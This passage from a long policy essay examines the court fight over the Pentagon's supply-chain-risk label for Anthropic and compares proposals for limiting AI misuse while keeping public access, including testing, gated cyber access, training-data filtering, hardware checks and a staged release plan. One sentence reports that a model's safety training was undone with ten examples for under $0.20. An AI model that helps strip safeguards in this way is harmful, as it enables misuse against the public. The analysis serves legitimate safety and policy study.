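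| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No. The law concerns sabotage by adversaries, and the record gave no good reason to expect it | Yes. Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes, unlawfully | No |
| Latest known status | Still in effect after the appeals ruling | Stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

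The courts drew different conclusions from much the same facts. By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model. The remaining concern was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, and in their memorandum they tied this largely to its public criticism. The Pentagon had also emailed the company on March 4, the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

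The appeals judges were more sympathetic to the Pentagon's worry about depending on an unpredictable product and a supplier it distrusted. At the hearing in May, two of them suggested that this might be enough, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines". That fear is reasonable for an army at war, but the Pentagon could have dealt with it by buying from someone else, which Lin's ruling left it free to do.

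ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes the dissent of Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who did not think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Henderson seems to have the better reading of what a supply-chain risk normally means, because a saboteur hides what a product will do, while Anthropic had put its limits in the contract.

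Since the rulings concern different laws, both can stand. It appears that the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, while the ban across the rest of government and on contractors' unrelated business remains blocked. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the appeals ruling leaves other contractors less certain of what could get them excluded. CCIA, a technology trade group, had supported Anthropic in court.

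On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

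### Can firms check states?

Anthropic did restrain the government a little. It refused a demand, explained why in public and obtained a ruling that the punishment was unlawful. The case also brought out emails and a memorandum that citizens would otherwise probably never have seen. A firm with good lawyers can also give weaker groups a case to join. Civil-liberties groups, 149 former judges and employees of rival AI companies filed arguments supporting Anthropic, according to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

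But the facts that helped Anthropic in California also show how little control it had. The company proved that it could not sabotage the Pentagon's copy of Claude because it could not see, change or switch off the model once the military had it. For the same reasons, it could not have known whether the Pentagon was obeying the two limits, or stopped it from breaking them. The limits existed only in a contract, so they depended on officials keeping their word or on someone inside reporting a breach.

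The Pentagon could also find substitutes. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Open weights would weaken a firm's refusal further, since an army can download a model as easily as a newspaper can, even if the licence forbids military use. Wide release would give citizens a tool of their own but remove one of the few limits a company can place on a state.

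Refusing is also expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than a hundred alarmed business customers contacted it. A smaller company might have given in before the deadline. Even Anthropic could not be sure the courts would protect it. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation, weighing what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of a military at war.

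Many people would not want firms to have this power. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but a critical supplier should not keep control over lawful military uses. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The objection is weaker where the law is out of date, because a use can then be lawful without any legislature having considered it. Even so, Congress could settle the matter for every supplier, and Anthropic only for its own product.

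A company also chooses whom to protect. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans but allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, so its stand protected citizens of other countries much less. The company kept working with the government throughout the dispute. By April, news reports filed in the California case indicated that the NSA had begun using Mythos, a model unavailable to the public.

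## Which rules could limit misuse and keep public access?

No single proposal would both stop serious misuse and keep the strongest AI open to everyone. Rules for hacking could do fairly well on both counts by combining independent tests before release, short restrictions with a fixed end, and legal limits on the agencies and companies that get a capability first. Biology is harder because defence there is much slower. The table compares nine proposals on four questions.

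| Proposal | What misuse could it prevent? | What access does it keep? | Who decides? | How could someone abuse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory testing | Release of models that greatly help attackers | Every model that passes | Testers and a government | Blocking a critic's model |
| Tiered open weights | Casual misuse of the most capable downloads | Free downloads below a threshold | Developers now, perhaps safety institutes later | Setting the threshold to protect closed rivals |
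| Safeguards from training | Misuse of skills the model never learned | Downloads without those skills | The developer | Removing facts that embarrass a government |
| Wider gated access | Misuse by people who fail vetting | Use by approved civic groups | An AI company, sometimes with a government | Refusing or watching inconvenient groups |
| Time limits | Attacks before defenders are ready | Everyone's, after a wait | Whoever can extend the limit | Renewing it for ever |
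| Hardware checks | Secret training and copying on a large scale | Most ordinary computing | Chip makers and governments | Monitoring users or switching them off |
| Stronger defences | Attacks that repairs can stop | All of it | Software makers and those who fund them | Steering the money to favoured firms |
| Publicly owned AI | None by itself | A basic model for everyone | A public agency | Reading citizens' requests |
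| Limits on states and firms | Surveillance and force by those with the best AI | No change for the public | Legislatures and courts | Making secret exceptions |

### Mandatory testing

*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes that qualified outsiders test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing. The testers could work for a public agency or for private bodies that the government licenses and inspects. They would look for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only over one of these dangers, and the law would need protections against political favouritism.

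In Anthropic's July post on open weights, Amodei applied the idea to both open and closed models and exempted less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. An open model that passed the tests could still be released for download, so this plan keeps more access than a ban would. But Amodei conceded that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part. Seventeen US senators have urged President Trump to negotiate such standards with Xi Jinping, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*.

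A threshold based on computing power would miss cheap changes to a finished model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. The method worked on an open model and on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could adapt. Testers would therefore have to measure what a model can do after tampering.

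Amodei compares the regulator to the FAA, which can ground an unsafe aircraft. The comparison is good but perhaps less reassuring than he intends, because the FAA also helped police keep news helicopters away from Ferguson.

The current American system differs from Amodei's plan on nearly every point. In May the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The framework that followed the June executive order is voluntary, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it excludes open models. The administration has classified the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for coverage, according to The Next Web. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reports that smaller laboratories fear customers will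 prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

An earlier draft was much stricter. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal say that in May officials planned a compulsory 60-day evaluation, then 75 days of use by a limited group, and a power to block dangerous models. Citing press reports, they say the plan became voluntary after executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected (李, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*). If that is right, Anthropic helped defeat one compulsory scheme shortly before its chief executive proposed another, though it may have objected only to the details.

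The two stages would have lasted about four and a half months, nearly as long as open models were taking to catch up at hacking. The public might therefore have got a new American model only shortly before a comparable open one appeared.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Two days later, Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and other groups asked the Senate to set binding standards, require independent audits and preserve stronger state laws, in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). Keeping state laws is particularly important for citizens' power to check governments and firms, because a state can still act when the federal regulator misuses its authority.

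### Notice, evidence and appeal

Good tests do little good if officials can restrict access to a model without them. In June, Anthropic showed that weaker models could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found, but Fable 5 was already offline because of the directive.

In an August 3 letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff, five senators made nine requests. They asked what standards officials use to judge a model too risky, which laws officials rely on, and who decides. They asked how a company receives notice, submits technical evidence and appeals, and how long each step takes. They also asked whether independent experts can take part, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable capability.

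Officials may informally ask a developer to change a model while hinting at an export control if it refuses. The senators' most pointed questions were what law permits this pressure and how the government records such requests so that public-records law still applies.

They wanted an unclassified reply within thirty days, and none appears to have become public. On August 7 the watchdog group Protect Democracy asked the Commerce Department for the framework's full text in its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026). The framework isn't classified, but an official told The Next Web that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Warren and Blumenthal separately asked for records of meetings with companies and an account of what happens when a model fails, both by October 19. The administration was still withholding the framework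 in early November.

The senators asked about remedies for "affected companies", so even with full answers, a hospital or newsroom that loses a model overnight would still have no hearing. One fix would be to let users submit evidence, and to make any emergency order lapse after fourteen days unless officials publish their reasons and an independent panel agrees. Under that rule, a decision would have been due on June 26, while the public was still waiting for Fable 5.

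### Tiered release of open weights

*Beyond the Binary* proposes leaving most models open to all. Only credentialed researchers could download the weights of models above a danger threshold, much as medical researchers apply for data from UK Biobank. Others could experiment with those models in a sandbox without downloading the weights.

Common thresholds for dangerous capabilities would be a clear improvement, because developers now set their own. In 2025 Anthropic flagged Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous in biology and other fields relevant to weapons, while DeepSeek freely published an updated R1 that did better on general tests. Those tests don't measure danger, and nobody outside the companies could tell whether the two decisions were consistent.

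Restricted downloads can leak. If 500 institutions hold the weights and each independently has a 0.2% chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%, and one leak is enough to defeat the restriction. With 50 institutions the chance falls to about 10%, but few people have access. Restricted downloads are therefore a poor choice for models that could enable catastrophic misuse. A sandbox is safer, but a newsroom that uses one loses the privacy that made open weights attractive.

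*Beyond the Binary* also raises the possibility that some future models will be too dangerous for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without them.

### Safeguards built in during training

Tampering is less of a risk when a developer removes a skill before publishing a model's weights. The best published test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text, which was more than ten times as long as models whose protections were added after their initial training. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated skills.

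But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many parameters as these models, and a larger model may be able to work out what its developer left out.

Filtering needs accurate labels, and anything the filter misses stays in the model. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by confining what a model learns about one subject to a separate set of parameters, which they could then delete. They removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge that a common "unlearning" method had suppressed. A developer could in principle keep the complete model for vetted scientists and publish a version without the deleted parameters. In the July post, Amodei called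 more recent work on modular training by Anthropic and AE Studio promising, but gave no results.

Both methods are less suited to hacking, because finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same knowledge as finding it to exploit it. For instance, Moonshot removed some of the cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, but the model kept most of its skill at writing exploits.

Developers decide what to filter out, and a government could press them to filter out accounts of a massacre. Publishing the filtered categories and letting outsiders test for other gaps would make this censorship harder to hide.

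### Who can get gated access today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for security work. These are the rules in late 2026.

| Tier | Who can apply | What approval allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Identity or business checks and secure accounts |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Simulated attacks and exploit development | Background checks, controlled devices, proof of past work, up to 75 users |
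| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | High-risk tests of critical systems | Review with the US government, up to 25 users |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Fewer refusals on some models, but usually not the newest | Identity checks, and a physical security key for individuals |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and specialised hacking models | Approved internal use, with separate approval for the strongest model |

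OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together. The gated GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol 1.5%, and Sol with Blue approval 2.0%. Blue approval, which is given to individuals, made almost no difference on these requests. It probably helps more with the simpler tasks it was meant for, such as investigating an attack.

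Anthropic lets non-profits and universities apply, and a newspaper could apply as a company. But applicants must describe their security work, which suits a university lab that studies spyware and probably doesn't suit a reporter with one leaked file. Neither company's rules mention newsrooms, public defenders or human rights groups.

Both companies also require authorisation from whoever controls the system under test. This is a sensible rule against hackers breaking into systems, but it also means that a group that suspects a ministry's benefits software is insecure needs the ministry's permission to test it. Examining spyware from a volunteer's phone is easier because the phone's owner can agree, although OpenAI bars approved users from extending their access to outside users or customers.

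One of Anthropic's rules favours citizens. In October, Anthropic said it was more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they might pass the capability on.

Losing access is easier than getting it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion when it sees activity that breaks its policies, and a refused applicant must wait seven days to reapply. OpenAI has apologised for an error of its own that disrupted some users' access, but told those who had to verify again that reapplying might not restore it. OpenAI also doesn't expect its vetting to prevent all misuse, according to its *Request Daybreak Access*.

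If these programmes were extended to civic groups, AI companies should not decide which groups qualify, because some, such as newspapers, may investigate those companies. An independent panel could approve groups under published criteria, give reasons for refusals and hear appeals. Groups with confidential sources would also need to store their own records.

Public defenders seldom need help with hacking, and their problem is more likely to be a prosecutor with better tools. Amodei proposes a stronger remedy for this than gated access, which is to give anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that case. This would help people contest decisions but not observe the state, because the right would apply only after the state had acted against them.

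### Restrictions that expire

An end date helps only if it is binding. Anthropic's November pause has no end date, and the FAA's "temporary" ban on drones near immigration agents was due to last 21 months. Commey's milestones also need a final date, or a developer could keep adding new ones. The restriction would end when the milestones were met or the final date arrived, whichever came first. Only an independent panel could extend it, and only once, with published reasons.

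It makes sense for restrictions on AI help with software flaws to expire, because developers fix more of the flaws while the restrictions are in force. For help with pathogens, a fixed end date would be reckless unless vaccines, screening or disease surveillance had improved by then. A compulsory review every six months would at least make officials restate their evidence.

### Hardware checks

People can copy published weights as easily as they copied encryption software, so Gomes looks for a control in the chips that run the weights. The main proposal, FlexHEG, would put AI chips in tamper-proof enclosures with a second processor that checks whether the chips are following agreed rules. This processor could verify, for instance, that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data.

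Gomes suggests three rules to start with. Chips would keep signed records of training runs above a threshold. The most capable models would run only as registered copies on approved hardware. Chips would also check in with an authority periodically and lose some of their abilities if they missed a deadline.

These rules might expose a secret training project or smuggled chips, but they would do little to stop someone from using an existing model on an old computer to write malware. Older chips would stay in use for years. Most secure computing today runs on general-purpose processors, which one study found to be about twelve times slower than AI chips for this work.

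The second rule is hard to reconcile with Gomes's claims that hardware checks are a way to keep weights open and that the rules would not restrict how people deploy models. If a frontier model runs only as a registered copy, people can't freely download it, and a newsroom that wanted privacy would have to tell an authority which model it was running.

The harm from surveillance could be much greater than that. Gomes warns that governments could use such chips to watch or shut down computing they find inconvenient, and that surveillance systems tend to acquire new purposes. The proposed protections are good: several parties must sign any shutdown, tamper-evident logs record every action, the rules expire unless renewed, and civil society groups can inspect the logs and challenge decisions. But governments are least likely to accept these protections in the countries that need them most. The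 signing parties might also not be independent of each other, since the Clipper chip's keys were divided between two bodies of the same government.

### Stronger defences and public AI

The Stimson Center argues for making targets harder to attack and spending less effort on keeping models from attackers. It suggests repairing known flaws faster and using systems that detect intruders by their behaviour, which can work even when nobody knows about the flaw being exploited. This approach doesn't reduce anyone's access to AI, and it still works when attackers use a stolen or foreign model, which access restrictions don't stop.

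The Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. That is 20 times the value of Anthropic's credits for open-source security. Even the Stimson Center accepts that temporarily restricting Mythos may have been right, since better defences take time to build.

Some companies now give customers a model's security fixes without giving them access to the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a tool that lets customers receive suggested fixes from Mythos but not ask it for exploits. This is probably the best option for a business that wants to protect itself. It is useless for investigating someone else's spyware, because the tool scans only code that the customer owns.

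Public ownership deals with a different problem, dependence on a few companies. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (Schneier, 2024) proposed that the US government fund models as a public service, like roads or the post, to set a standard of price and quality that companies would have to match. In 2025, Switzerland's public universities released a model of this kind, Apertus, which is open and has up to 70 billion parameters but was well behind the most capable models.

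A public model limits misuse only if it has its own safeguards. If a government agency hosts it, the agency could see who is preparing an appeal against the government. Publishing the weights avoids that, and so would having libraries or universities host the model without keeping records of requests. Schneier wants the agency to be transparent and accountable. That is the right condition, but the secrecy of the current testing framework suggests it would be hard to meet.

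### Limits on those who keep the capability

Most of the proposals so far restrict the public or help it catch up, and few apply to the agencies and companies that hold the best models in the meantime. Some government versions are deliberately less restricted. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* says these models refuse less when they handle classified material. That is reasonable for an analyst whose job is to read such material, but it makes outside limits on the analyst's agency more important.

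Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and have courts and legislatures oversee those used abroad. He would also stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk from private companies for surveillance and policing. The limit on buying data may matter most to ordinary people, because AI makes such data much more revealing.

Firms need limits as well. Amodei writes that neither governments nor companies can safely control very capable AI alone. One check he offers is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. But the trust is a weak substitute for an outside inspector because Anthropic designed it for itself. A law could require developers to log how their own staff use unreleased models and to let an auditor read the logs.

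All such limits are hard to enforce when officials use AI in secret, as Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon showed. An inspector with security clearance and a duty to report to the legislature could check whether officials were following the limits. Citizens would still have to trust the inspector, but that takes less trust than relying on the agency.

### One model from testing to release

Suppose a developer finishes a model that, like Mythos Preview in April, finds unknown software flaws far better than anything the public has. The schedule below is hypothetical and combines several of the proposals.

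| Days | Stage | Who holds the capability | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–30 | Testing | The developer's staff, independent testers and the government's testing body | They may use it only for tests, and the testers publish a summary |
| 30–60 | Defender-first window | Also maintainers of widely used software, and security teams at hospitals and utilities | Government agencies may defend their networks with it but not attack anyone |
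| 60–120 | Civic access | Also approved universities, newsrooms and groups that check phones for spyware | An independent panel approves them, and they keep their own records |
| From 120 | Public release | Everyone, on the developer's servers | The model finds flaws for anyone but writes exploits only for approved users |
| 150 or later | Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | Testers first strip the safeguards and test the model again |

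The usefulness of a civic stage depends on what other models are available. Mythos Preview's lead over open models lasted a little under five months, so a civic stage that began in the fifth month would have been almost useless. Starting on day 60 would have given spyware investigators about three months with the capability before they could download something similar. Anthropic did not let outside researchers apply for Mythos until the autumn.

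Admitting these groups adds some risk. If the panel approved a hundred groups with five users each, 500 more people would have access. Seven firms at Anthropic's limit of 75 users each would add 525. Small charities may be easier to hack than security firms, but the model stays on the developer's servers, so a hacker would get an account that the developer can close, not the model's weights.

The schedule also needs rules for unexpected events. If testers found that the model gave real help with pathogens, the developer would block that capability and withhold the weights unless it could remove the capability permanently. If a rival released an equally capable open model on day 90, the public stage should start at once, because waiting would no longer hinder anyone who could download the rival model. If important repairs were behind schedule on day 110, the panel could grant one 30-day extension.

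The ban on attacks would be the hardest condition to enforce. The NSA has reportedly used Mythos in cyberattacks, and an agency that holds the best tool for breaking into an adversary's network will not want to wait four months. Congress might well grant the NSA an exception. If it does, it should at least require the agency to report the flaws it used once each operation ends, because anyone else who finds those flaws could use them to break into citizens' phones.
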